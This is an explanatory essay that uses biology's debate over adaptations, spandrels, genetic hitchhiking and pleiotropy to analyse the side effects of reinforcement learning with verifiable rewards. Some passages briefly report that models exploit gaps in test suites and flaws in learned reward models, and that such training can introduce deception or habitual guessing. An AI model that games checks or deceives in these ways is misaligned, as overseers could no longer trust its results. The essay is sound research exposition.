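# By-products of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: what biology's debate over adaptation can and cannot explain

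## Natural selection and reinforcement learning on checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem, for example, and the program compares its final answer with the known solution. The training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly to make "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer.

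The program scores only the answer, yet training also changes how the model reasons, how readily it guesses, and sometimes how it behaves on tasks unrelated to mathematics. Evolutionary biologists face a similar problem. When selection favours one feature of an animal, other features change along with it, and biologists have to work out which feature was selected and which changed as a by-product. Darwin had noticed this in domestic breeding. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) quotes his remark that a breeder who keeps selecting for one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure".

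### Natural selection in outline

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both discovered natural selection, and Darwin worked it out at length in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Any population would grow geometrically if nothing held it back, but food shortages, predators and hard winters mean that only some of the animals born go on to breed. The animals also differ from one another. In one of Darwin's examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and so starve less often. They leave more cubs, which inherit the long legs, so the next generation has longer legs on average. Over many generations, this process can build something as elaborate as an eye from a patch of light-sensitive tissue.

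In the 1970s the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three conditions. Individuals must vary. The variation must be heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. And different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. All three are necessary. If wolves grew long legs only because they were well fed as pups, long-legged wolves could leave more offspring every year without the population's legs getting any longer. Philosophers have since found exceptions, such as populations that meet the conditions but don't change because selection keeps several variants in balance. Still, the conditions make a decent checklist, and they aren't specific to wolves. Theorists have applied them to the immune system and to the spread of cultural habits, so it is reasonable to apply them to a training procedure too.

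### From a prompt to an update

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the computer draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model's parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine these probabilities. Pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict a large body of existing text, gives the parameters their initial values.

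In RLVR, the *prompt* is the text the model receives, and a *completion* is one full output sampled for that prompt, from the first token to the last. A reasoning model's completion consists of its working, called the *chain of thought*, followed by the answer. The *policy* is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over completions for each prompt. When training changes the policy, some completions become more probable and others less.

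Each round of training begins by sampling several completions for the same prompt. The sampling is random, so the completions differ, which supplies the variation. The setup in *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) is typical of research practice, with eight completions per prompt, usually 256 prompts per batch, and 1,000 training steps. A program then checks every answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the check may be an exact match of numbers or strings. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also lists unit tests for programs and checks of citations against retrieved documents.

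A raw score of 1 means little until one knows how hard the problem was. The most common way of dealing with this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each completion with its siblings. If a group of G completions earns rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of completion i is

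$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Take a group of eight in which four answers are right. The rewards are four 1s and four 0s, so the mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, which makes the standard deviation 0.5 as well. Each right completion therefore gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. (These round numbers assume that one averages the squared deviations over all eight completions. Some software divides by seven instead, and the advantages shrink to about ±0.94.)

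If only one completion in eight is right, it gets about +2.65 and the seven failures get about −0.38 each. If seven are right, they get about +0.38 each and the one failure gets about −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts the model nearly always fails or nearly always gets right. When all eight completions are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal.

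The update then shifts the parameters slightly to make the tokens of above-average completions more probable and those of below-average completions less probable. Most recipes limit the size of this shift. In the eight-completion setup above, the training objective does not improve further when a token's probability moves more than a fifth beyond its old value. The updated model produces the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

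RLVR has variation and differential success, but inheritance fits the comparison less well. Completions have no offspring, and a single set of parameters passes from one round to the next. This limits how literally one can treat completions as a breeding population, even though, as Frank (2025) argues in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, the same mathematics describes both kinds of change. In RLVR, people also decide in advance what will count as success. In that respect it is closer to artificial selection, such as pigeon breeding, than to natural selection.

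### The check sees the answer, the update covers everything

GRPO calculates one advantage for each completion and applies it to every token (*Learning from Own Solutions*, 2026), whether the token belongs to the answer, a decisive step in the working or a filler phrase at the start.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, which is 408, and the model produces eight completions. Three reason correctly and answer 408. A fourth also reaches 408, but through two errors that cancel, taking 17 × 20 to be 350 and 17 × 4 to be 58. A fifth reasons correctly to 408 but miscopies the answer as 480. The other three make arithmetic errors and give wrong answers. Four of the eight answers are right, as in the worked example, so every token in the completion with the cancelling errors gets +1, including the bad arithmetic, while the completion that only miscopied its answer gets −1.

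That looks like a poor way to teach reasoning. On average it does better than one might fear. Four of the eight completions contained sound working, and their advantages were +1, +1, +1 and −1, an average of +0.5. The four with unsound working average −0.5. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this observation into a theorem. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and p the share of completions whose reasoning is sound. For a large group with standard deviation σ, the expected advantage works out at

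- (1 − p)(α − β) / σ for sound reasoning, and
- −p(α − β) / σ for unsound reasoning.

As long as α is greater than β, sound reasoning gains on average, even though nothing checks the reasoning itself. Wen and colleagues justify this condition by the knowledge a model has from pretraining, but they accept that it can fail. If a model holds a mistaken belief that tends to produce right answers, training will strengthen the belief.

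In their own experiment, they repeated a published training recipe on a model with 32 billion parameters and had another language model grade the working. After 400 steps, the model answered most of its training questions correctly nearly every time. On those questions, the typical share of right answers backed by sound working had risen, but only to about 70 per cent. Language models grade proofs imperfectly, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The formula explains the plateau. Once every answer in a group is right, all the advantages are zero, so the group puts no further pressure on the model to favour sound working.

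A developer could grade the working directly. *DeepSeekMath* also tried this, using a trained model to score each step. But the reward then depends on a learned judge again, and RLVR is attractive largely because it doesn't need one.

### Where the method came from

Before RLVR, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models used human preferences. People ranked a model's answers, and developers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. They then used PPO to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a function that verifies the answer, and named the method RLVR. It still used PPO. *DeepSeekMath* had introduced GRPO earlier, but with a learned reward model.

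The Chinese company DeepSeek combined checked answers with GRPO in its R1 models of 2025. According to Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, its developers avoided learned reward models partly because models trained against them at large scale tend to exploit their flaws. One version, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and that was enough for it to start writing out intermediate steps. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 from its existing model at $294,000, which is very little by industry standards (Raschka, *The State Of LLMs 2025*). OpenAI had started the trend toward reasoning models with o1 in September 2024, and nearly every other major laboratory had followed by the end of 2025 (Willison, 2025).

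In December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison, called RLVR "the de facto new major stage" in building a language model. There is no sign of a retreat in 2026. Soubki and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a standard part of training, with a rapidly growing computing budget. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI listed reinforcement learning, pretraining and alignment as the work behind its new flagship model. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, further pretrained an open model and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) applied RLVR to a model with only 0.8 billion parameters.

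RLVR alone seldom explains how a commercial model behaves. Even R1's training alternated RLVR with training on worked examples and on human preferences. A behaviour seen in the finished model may come from any of these stages, so a run like R1-Zero, or an experiment that changes one thing at a time, is much better evidence of what checked rewards do.

### What designers want, what the check rewards, what training changes

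It is easy to slide from any one of these to another, and much confusion about side effects comes from doing so.

Designers usually want something broad: a model that solves problems by sound reasoning, reports when it is stuck, and behaves decently elsewhere. The check rewards something narrower, which can be read from its code. For R1, it rewarded a correct final answer in a specified format, with a bonus for putting the reasoning between a particular pair of tags. R1's habit of using those tags is therefore a rewarded behaviour, however arbitrary it looks. Some developers also reward other things, such as well-supported citations or declining to answer at the right moments. A test suite with a gap rewards programs that exploit it, whatever its authors intended. Nobody can therefore call a change "unrewarded" without first examining what the reward in question actually reinforces.

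Reinforcing a completion can also change the model's replies to every other prompt, because the same parameters produce them all. A *trait* is any measurable property of an organism, of a completion, or of a model's internal activity, such as a completion's length or whether it goes over its working a second time. Soubki and colleagues define a trait by a scoring function that assigns a number to each pair of prompt and completion, and the average score is the level of the trait at that point in training. A *disposition* is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including ones it was not trained on. We can measure a trait from a single completion, but we have to test the model in many settings to establish a disposition, because a model that double-checks its sums may not double-check a legal argument.

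Reinforcement learning on checked answers almost certainly causes changes that the check does not test for. Tu and colleagues collect reports of several, including that models become less likely to leave a question unanswered, though they add that other kinds of reasoning-focused training produce similar effects. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can introduce unintended strategies such as deception. Better reasoning is also a change that the check does not test for, although people tend not to count it because they wanted it.

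It is still unclear which changes of this kind to expect, and how to find out. An investigator who finds a disposition in a trained model would want to know whether training favoured it because it helped produce right answers, whether it came along with something else that did, or whether the model already had it before reinforcement learning on checked answers began.

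## Adaptations, by-products and the dispute over them

In the strict sense, a trait is an adaptation for a task if it is present today because earlier bearers performed that task better than rivals without it, and left more offspring as a result. In everyday speech, an adaptation is any feature that suits an animal to the way it lives. The biologist George Williams argued for the stricter usage in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), where he called adaptation "a special and onerous concept" and asked his colleagues to use it only when necessary. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, quote his condition that the feature must owe its design to "a long period of selection for effectiveness in this particular role". Williams called the task the trait's *function*, and anything else useful that the trait happens to do an *effect*.

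Darwin had already made this distinction. The skull of a young mammal consists of separate plates, and the gaps between them (the sutures) let the head squeeze through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to climb out of a broken egg, have sutures too. Darwin inferred that sutures come from the way skulls grow, and that mammals later took advantage of them. On Williams's definition, sutures are therefore not an adaptation for birth, even though many mammals could hardly be born without them.

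Walter Bock, another biologist of the period, rejected this definition. He counted as an adaptation any feature that now helps an animal survive and reproduce, whatever its history. His definition is easier to apply because biologists can observe what a feature does today, but it doesn't explain why the feature is there, which is what researchers want to know about an odd habit in a trained model. Such a habit may please users or raise scores on a new test without having spread during training for that reason.

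### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober used one of his son's toys as an illustration in a 1984 passage, reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model (2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of plastic discs with holes in them. The holes are largest in the top disc and get smaller with each disc below. After a good shake, the smallest balls lie at the bottom. Balls of the same size happen to have the same colour, and the smallest are black.

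So the black balls end up at the bottom, and there has been selection *of* black balls. There has equally been selection *of* small balls, since they are the same balls. But the toy selects *for* smallness only. As Sober puts it, "'Selection for' focuses on causes; 'selection of' picks out effects." If someone painted the small balls pink, they would still fall through. A large black ball would stay at the top. Somebody who saw only the heap at the bottom couldn't tell which property had mattered, and would have to inspect the holes or try balls that break the match between size and colour. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor later denied that natural selection can favour one of two traits over the other when they always occur together.)

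The toy is simpler than most real cases in that its holes act on size directly. Long legs help Darwin's wolves only by helping them catch prey, so selection for catching prey is also selection for long legs.

The same goes for checked answers. If going over the working a second time makes a right answer more likely, training selects for going over the working, even though the program checks only the answer. If a filler phrase makes no difference to the answer but appears in successful completions, training selects completions that contain the phrase without selecting for the phrase itself. So not every trait that the check ignores is a by-product.

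*Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) defines a by-product as a trait that occurs because it is coupled to an adaptation. Bones are white because they contain a lot of calcium, which selection presumably favoured because it makes them strong. Similarly, a light bulb is designed only to give light, but its glowing filament also gives off heat. The belly button is left over from the umbilical cord, which fed the unborn child, and nobody has shown that it helps people survive.

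### The argument from San Marco

Few biologists would object to any of this. They disagree about how often by-products occur and whether biologists look for them. The dispute began in earnest with *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, whose three conditions for natural selection opened the comparison with training. The paper begins by describing a church.

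The central dome of San Marco in Venice rests on four rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a *spandrel*. Each of the four spandrels has a mosaic showing an evangelist at the top and, in the narrowing part below, a man pouring water from a pitcher to represent one of the biblical rivers. Setting a dome on four arches always creates four such spaces, and the mosaicists used them. The figures fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect had shaped the building around them.

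Gould and Lewontin accuse many biologists of making the visitor's mistake about animals, a habit they call the adaptationist programme.

1. The adaptationist divides an organism into traits and explains each one separately, as a good design for some use. Organisms grow as wholes, so many of these "traits" may never have been free to evolve on their own.
2. For each trait, the adaptationist thinks of a use and accepts it if it sounds plausible and is consistent with natural selection. With a little imagination, one can think of a plausible use for almost anything.
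3. When the proposed use turns out to be wrong, the adaptationist proposes another, or assumes that somebody will find one. If a part seems badly designed, the explanation is that it pays for a better design elsewhere.
4. As a result, the belief that the trait is an adaptation for *something* never faces a test, and other kinds of explanation never get a hearing.

Their best evidence for the second and third steps is David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident males were away. He did this three times, ten days apart, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and, less fiercely, their own mates. Later they largely lost interest. Barash reasoned that a male has most to fear from a rival before the eggs are laid, when he might still end up raising another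 male's chicks.

An obvious alternative explanation is that the birds recognised the dummy. Barash could have checked by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't. When Morton and colleagues repeated the study on eastern bluebirds, the males did not attack their mates at any stage. The team then suggested that spare females might be scarce in this species, so males would do better to be "respectful", and concluded that both studies were consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin ask what use a theory is if no careful study can count against it.

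They don't deny that natural selection is the most important cause of evolution. They want biologists to take five other possibilities seriously:

- **Chance.** A variant can spread by luck, without any selection for it.
- **Selection on something else.** Some mites, flies and beetles that feed on short-lived fungi reproduce while still larvae. Selection favoured fast breeding, and the juvenile body came with it.
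- **Selection without better design, or good design without selection.** A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread even if all the extra young starve. Conversely, many corals suit the local current because the current moulds them as they grow.
- **Several good solutions.** *Cerion* land snails on windy Bahamian coasts have evolved thick, white, squat shells by different routes of growth. There need be no reason why one island's snails took one route rather than another.
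- **A later use for something already there**, as with the mosaics.

### Replies to the argument

Critics started with the building. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a builder can support a round dome over a square space in several ways, such as bridging each corner with a small arch. He thought the builders of San Marco chose curved triangles, which architects call pendentives, because they make a good surface for mosaics. That would make them adaptations. Gould replied in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (1997) that he and Lewontin had meant the number of the spaces and their roughly triangular shape, which follow inevitably from the design.

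Both sides have a point, because they are explaining different things. Standing a dome on four arches unavoidably leaves four corners, but someone chose how to fill them. The question "Why are there pendentives?" combines the question of why there are corners to fill with the question of why they were filled that way.

Olson (2019), in *Spandrels and trait delimitation*, agrees with the critics about the building and adds that after forty years biologists had published virtually no examples of spandrels. At least one candidate has appeared since. *Low internal air space in plants with crassulacean acid metabolism* (2023) proposes that the shortage of air gaps in the leaves of plants that take in carbon dioxide at night may be a spandrel.

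Olson also questions whether the space is a trait at all, which is a harder problem. Selection requires variation, and if arches can't exist without the space between them, there was never a population in which some arches had the space and others lacked it. Selection therefore can't have favoured the space, but it is then unclear why the space should be counted in addition to the arches, since we don't count the hole in a ring as a second object that the jeweller made. Olson concludes that the metaphor remains useful only for raising the unsolved problem of how to divide organisms into traits.

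That problem affects Gould and Lewontin's opponents at least as much. To find out whether most traits are adaptations, one has to count traits, and DiFrisco and Ramsey (2023), in *Adaptationism and Trait Individuation*, doubt that anyone can. If a trait is defined as something that selection has shaped, most traits are adaptations by definition. If a trait is anything that *could* respond to selection, there are far too many. Weber, for example, bred flies to change the shape of an apparently arbitrary patch of wing less than 0.2 millimetres across, while leaving the rest of the wing largely alone. Soubki and colleagues define a language model's traits just as permissively, as a score for each prompt and completion. Longer reasoning, more frequent checking and more use of the word "wait" could be three traits or one.

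Another objection is that adaptive explanations are untestable stories. Buss and colleagues answer that a serious adaptive hypothesis names a specific problem and predicts features that solve it reliably, precisely and economically. Proposing one means claiming that chance, or coupling to something else, would be very unlikely to produce all those features together, and each further feature that fits strengthens the claim. The bluebird case supports them in one respect, since Barash's hypothesis failed when Morton and colleagues tested it on a related species.

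The biologist Ernst Mayr defended asking what a trait is for by pointing to the results. He called the question "the basis for every advance in physiology" (quoted in Godfrey-Smith 2001, *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*). "Every" is too strong, but the record is impressive. William Harvey's discovery of the circulation of the blood, for example, owed much to asking what the valves in the veins were for. Even failed predictions can help, because the way an animal falls short of the best design may show what constrains it.

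These are good answers to the complaint about individual stories, but they are weaker against the complaint that biologists replace each failed story with another. It is reasonable to try a second adaptive hypothesis after the first fails, and perhaps a third, but at some point somebody ought to test the by-product hypothesis directly. Gould and Lewontin suggest how to do this for *Tyrannosaurus*. Its tiny forelimbs may have shrunk because of how its head and hind limbs grew, which biologists can investigate by comparing how these parts scale with one another in related animals.

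Mayr also claimed that Gould and Lewontin's alternatives all rest on natural selection and so belong within the adaptationist programme. This is plainly false of chance and partly true of by-products. Selection for calcium is part of the full explanation of why bones are white, but that doesn't make whiteness an adaptation. A biologist who calls a trait a by-product still gives selection a part in its history, and disagrees with the adaptationist only about what the selection was for.

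The paper's merits are still disputed, and *The Elephant and the Spandrel* (2024) describes some of the exchanges as among the testier in recent evolutionary biology. The paper's main concepts have been less controversial, and by 2012 *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* treated them as ordinary textbook material.

### Three claims called adaptationism

One reason the argument lasted so long is that "adaptationism" can mean several things. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three:

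- *Empirical adaptationism* holds that selection is so powerful, and so little constrained, that one can predict and explain most evolutionary outcomes from selection alone.
- *Explanatory adaptationism* holds that the apparent design of organisms is the most important thing for biology to explain, and that selection explains it.
- *Methodological adaptationism* holds that looking for adaptations is the best way to study organisms, whatever one eventually finds.

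None of these claims implies another. Richard Dawkins, on Godfrey-Smith's reading, usually defends only the explanatory claim. That claim can stand even if most genetic change at the molecular level is due to chance, as the neutral theory holds, because chance doesn't produce eyes. Williams seems to have thought selection very powerful but rejected the third claim, since he wanted researchers to call something an adaptation only when they had to. Someone who thinks by-products are common may still begin by looking for functions, because functions are easier to find.

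The claims also need different kinds of support. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed a test for a version of the empirical one. For each of many traits, a researcher builds a model that contains only selection, then asks whether adding the other causes would much improve its predictions. If it rarely would, the test favors adaptationism. Godfrey-Smith prefers to compare the selection model with others of similar complexity, because a model containing only chance might have predicted the trait just as well. One can judge the methodological claim by its track record. No such test will settle the explanatory claim, which Godfrey-Smith thinks belongs more to philosophy than to biology. Toenails have an evolutionary history just as eyes do, and people find eyes more astonishing partly because of human psychology.

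In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick argues that the explanatory claim is a ranking of questions, with those about adaptation at the centre of biology and the rest subordinate to them. Novick objects to treating it as one position alongside the other two claims, which depend on this ranking for their justification even though they don't logically imply it.

Novick borrows an example from the philosopher Tim Lewens that helps show why. An animal runs on its hind legs, so long hind legs make it faster, while long forelegs only get in the way. Because its development links the two pairs, it can have only four long legs or four short ones, and selection favours the long-legged form. Selection explains why four long legs beat four short ones, but development explains why no animal ever turned up with long hind legs and short forelegs. Anyone who says without qualification that selection explains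 the long forelegs has decided that only competition between existing forms matters. A student of development would not dispute the weaker claim that selection explains why the long-legged form won.

Novick considers the ranking indefensible and concludes that every kind of adaptationism therefore fails. That conclusion depends on using "adaptationism" only for the bolder claims, and Novick admits that the argument has the form of "no true Scotsman", so the disagreement is partly about a label. The advice about questions is useful either way. "Why does this model check its work?" can mean why it does so *rather than* answering immediately, as it did in some other completions. Training that checks the model's answers may explain that. The question can also mean why the model ever produced completions in which it checks its work, and pretraining may explain that.

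### By-products that find a use, and organs that lose one

Gould and Vrba coined *exaptation* for a feature that is useful now but that selection did not build for its present role. Some exaptations began as adaptations for something else. Feathers, for example, may have evolved for warmth and only later been used for flight. Others, such as the sutures in a mammal's skull on Darwin's account, did not begin as adaptations. A trait that arose as a by-product and later became useful is both a by-product and an exaptation.

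Many molluscs have a pattern of slanting, V-shaped lines on their shells, which may appear as ribs, as colouring or in the shell mineral itself. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher, whose work Gould and Lewontin describe, argued that the pattern comes from the way the shell grows and usually does nothing. Some clams with the coloured version live buried in sediment, where nothing can see it. But in one flattened clam, *Corculum cardissa*, the pattern forms translucent triangles in an otherwise opaque shell, and algae live under them in partnership with the clam. In another species the coloured lines serve as camouflage and vary much less from one individual to the next, which suggests that selection is now refining them. In that species, the pattern is a by-product in origin, an exaptation for camouflage, and an adaptation in its finer details.

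The spotted hyena is a harder case. The female has a clitoris as large as the male's penis and a false scrotum, and when two hyenas meet they inspect each other's genitals. Hans Kruuk, the leading authority on the species, inferred that the female's organs evolved for this ceremony. Gould and Vrba suggest instead that selection favoured females made large and dominant by high levels of male hormones, that the same hormones enlarged their genitals, and that the ceremony came later. In 1979 Racey and Skinner found that female spotted hyenas have as much of these hormones in their blood as males. In the two related species they compared, females have much less, are not dominant, and lack the unusual organs.

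This is stronger evidence that size, dominance and genitals are linked than it is about which of them selection favoured. Gould and Vrba concede that selection for conspicuous genitals could instead have raised the hormones, with dominance following as the by-product, though they think this explanation is forced.

A *vestige* has the opposite history to an exaptation, since it once had a function and lost it. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* (2016) notes that Darwin called such organs rudiments. A vestige can look like a by-product because neither may do anything now, but selection once favoured the vestige for what it did. Sometimes both words apply to the same organ. The forelimbs of *Tyrannosaurus* descend from longer limbs that its ancestors put to ordinary use, and they were vestiges to the extent that they had lost that use. Their small size was a by-product if Gould and Lewontin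 are right about growth.

### What a by-product claim requires

To show that a trait is a by-product, biologists have to identify the trait that selection favoured and explain why the other comes with it. For example, selection favoured the strength that calcium gives bones, and whiteness comes with it because calcium salts are white. Failing to find a function for a trait is not enough, since the trait might be a vestige, have spread by chance, or have a use that nobody has thought of.

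By-product explanations are often weak on why the selected trait would bring the by-product with it. Buss and colleagues report Gould's suggestion that art, commerce and war are incidental consequences of the large human brain. Selection plausibly favoured a large brain, but this hardly explains why a large brain should lead to war. As it stands, the idea is no better supported than the adaptive stories Gould complained about. Brain size itself is a better example, because in breeding experiments on mice the selected trait was known and brain size changed with it. Among adults of a single warm-blooded species, brain size rises with body size, with an exponent of about 0.2 to 0.4. From the mouse experiments, which Gould and Lewontin cite, Russell Lande calculated that selection for body size alone changes brain size with an exponent of 0.35. At that rate, doubling body size makes the brain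 about 27 per cent larger.

Claims about trained models have to meet the same two requirements. When only right answers are rewarded, a guess is sometimes rewarded and a blank never is, so the reward selects for guessing on the training problems. This makes it implausible to call the drop in unanswered questions that Tu and colleagues mention a by-product of better reasoning on those problems. A by-product claim is plausible only for guessing elsewhere, such as on a medical question that no program ever scored, and whoever makes it has to explain why a habit rewarded in mathematics should carry over to medicine.

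## How a trait can spread without being selected for

A by-product can be connected to the trait that selection favoured in several ways, and some traits change without any such connection. Some connections disappear when breeding reshuffles the genes, while others last as long as the mechanism that produces them, a difference that will be important for trained models.

### Neighbours on a chromosome

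Genes sit in a row along chromosomes, and parents pass on long stretches of chromosome in one piece. If the bearers of a useful mutation multiply, they also spread the versions of neighbouring genes that were on the single chromosome where the mutation arose, whether or not those versions are useful. Biologists call this *genetic hitchhiking*.

It has a limit. When an animal or plant makes eggs, sperm or pollen, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, a process called *recombination*. An exchange between the useful mutation and its neighbour separates them, but if the two genes lie close together, such exchanges are rare. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, calculated how far the effect reaches. Let *c* be the chance per generation that recombination separates the two genes, *s* the advantage of the useful mutation, and *N* the size of the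 population. Consider a rival version of the neighbouring gene that was missing from the original chromosome. By the time the useful mutation has taken over, the rival retains roughly this fraction of its earlier frequency:

$$\frac{c}{s}\ln N$$

In a population of a million, with an advantage of 10 per cent, the rival keeps about 1.4 per cent of its frequency if *c* is one in 10,000, and 13 per cent if *c* is one in 1,000. At one in 200, it keeps about half, though the formula gives 69 per cent because it is accurate only for close neighbours. Hitchhiking is therefore usually a local effect, but Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, thinks it probably has a large effect on how variable bacteria are when they seldom recombine.

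One example from nature is the monkeyflowers at Copperopolis, California, which have colonised the ground around a copper mine dating from the 1860s. Nearly all of them tolerate copper, compared with about 9 per cent of monkeyflowers in the surrounding area. They also carry a genetic factor that kills many of their offspring when botanists cross them with certain other populations, including one from Wales. Early experiments never separated the two traits, so a single gene seemed likely to cause both.

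Wright, Lloyd and colleagues (2013), in *Indirect Evolution of Hybrid Lethality Due to Linkage with Selected Locus*, raised 4,340 plants and looked for recombination near the copper tolerance gene. They crossed 18 of the recombinant plants with a Welsh plant. Two of the 18 broke the usual link between tolerance and dying seedlings. One did not tolerate copper but still produced unusually many dying seedlings, and the other tolerated copper but produced unusually few. Tolerance and lethality must therefore come from two different genes, and selection for copper tolerance probably carried the lethal one along. However, the strongest sign of selection lies beside the lethal gene, which simple hitchhiking would not predict, so Wright and colleagues can't completely exclude the possibility that selection favoured that gene too.

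Plant breeders have used recombination to undo a side effect of this kind. In the Green Revolution of the 1960s, they bred short rice that gives high yields and doesn't topple over, but the new varieties coped badly with drought. Vikram, Swamy and colleagues (2015), in *Drought susceptibility of modern rice varieties*, traced part of the problem to a stretch of DNA close to the height gene. Most tall, traditional plants with the drought-tolerant version of this stretch also had the tall version of the height gene, so breeders who chose short plants unwittingly discarded both. The team then found plants in which recombination had occurred on both sides of the height gene. From these they bred three lines that were about as short as the popular variety Swarna and yielded more than it did in a severe drought.

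The counterpart in training is a habit that becomes more likely because it happens to appear in completions that earn reward. It stops becoming more likely once the model samples enough completions that have the habit but fail, or that succeed without it. Soubki and colleagues use "trait hitchhiking" more broadly, for any trait that the reward does not explicitly target but that changes as training shifts probability among completions, whatever connects the trait to reward. By that definition, even a habit that helps the model reach right answers can be a hitchhiker.

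### One gene, several effects

In *pleiotropy*, one gene affects several traits. Short wheat tends to have small grains and to need a lot of nitrogen fertiliser, a drawback similar to the one in rice, but in wheat the dwarfing gene itself is the cause. The usual dwarfing versions of the gene make proteins that hold back growth build up, which shortens the stem. The same proteins block another protein that switches on genes for using nitrogen. Crossing can't separate the two effects, because the same proteins cause both.

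Song, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing brassinosteroid signalling enhances grain yield in semi-dwarf wheat*, avoided this by shortening wheat through a different hormone. They studied a deletion, present in only 12 of 556 wheat varieties and lines, that removes the dwarfing gene and two of its neighbours. Losing one of those neighbours shortens the plant. In field trials, wheat with the deletion was about as short as closely related wheat with the ordinary dwarfing gene, but it yielded 12 per cent more and took up nitrogen better.

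Gene editing separated the effects of the two genes. Plants that lost only the dwarfing gene grew 14 centimetres taller and had heavier grains. Plants that lost only the neighbouring gene grew 8 centimetres shorter and had slightly lighter grains. So the new mechanism also reduces grain weight as a side effect, but by less.

Rice has both kinds of side effect. According to Song and colleagues, its dwarfing gene also causes the growth-repressing proteins to build up and makes the plant use nitrogen less efficiently. Recombination restored drought tolerance in the new lines, but they still carry the dwarfing gene, so they presumably still need the extra fertiliser.

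If two traits go together because of linkage, a large enough search should find individuals that have one without the other, whereas if one gene causes both, no search should find any. But a failed search is weak evidence that one gene causes both. Botanists had worked on the Copperopolis plants for about thirty years before anyone separated tolerance from lethality.

The counterpart of pleiotropy in a network is an internal mechanism that contributes both to the rewarded behaviour and to something else. Training strengthens both, no matter how varied the problems are.

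### The size of a correlated response

Breeders can predict how much an unselected trait will move. They use the multivariate breeder's equation, also called the Lande equation after Russell Lande, who made the estimate for mouse brains mentioned earlier:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\beta$$

Here Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The *selection gradient* β gives the effect of each trait on relative fitness with the other traits held constant. *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures* (Watanabe, 2023) defines it through partial regression. *G* is the additive genetic covariance matrix, where "additive" refers to the part of genetic variation that makes offspring predictably resemble their parents. The diagonal entries of *G* give the amount of this variation in each trait, and the other entries give how much of it each pair of traits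 shares.

Take two traits, each with a genetic variance of 1, and a covariance of 0.6 between them. Selection acts on the first trait with a gradient of 0.5, and the second has no effect on fitness:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first trait rises by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The second rises by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, although it doesn't affect survival or breeding. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses the same equation to separate each trait's *direct* response, which comes from its own variance, from its *indirect* response, which comes from its covariance with other traits. In this example, the first trait's change is all direct and the second's is all indirect.

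A breeder could keep the second trait from changing by selecting against it with a gradient of −0.3, since its change would then be 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0. But because the traits covary, this would also reduce the first trait's gain from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32, a loss of more than a third.

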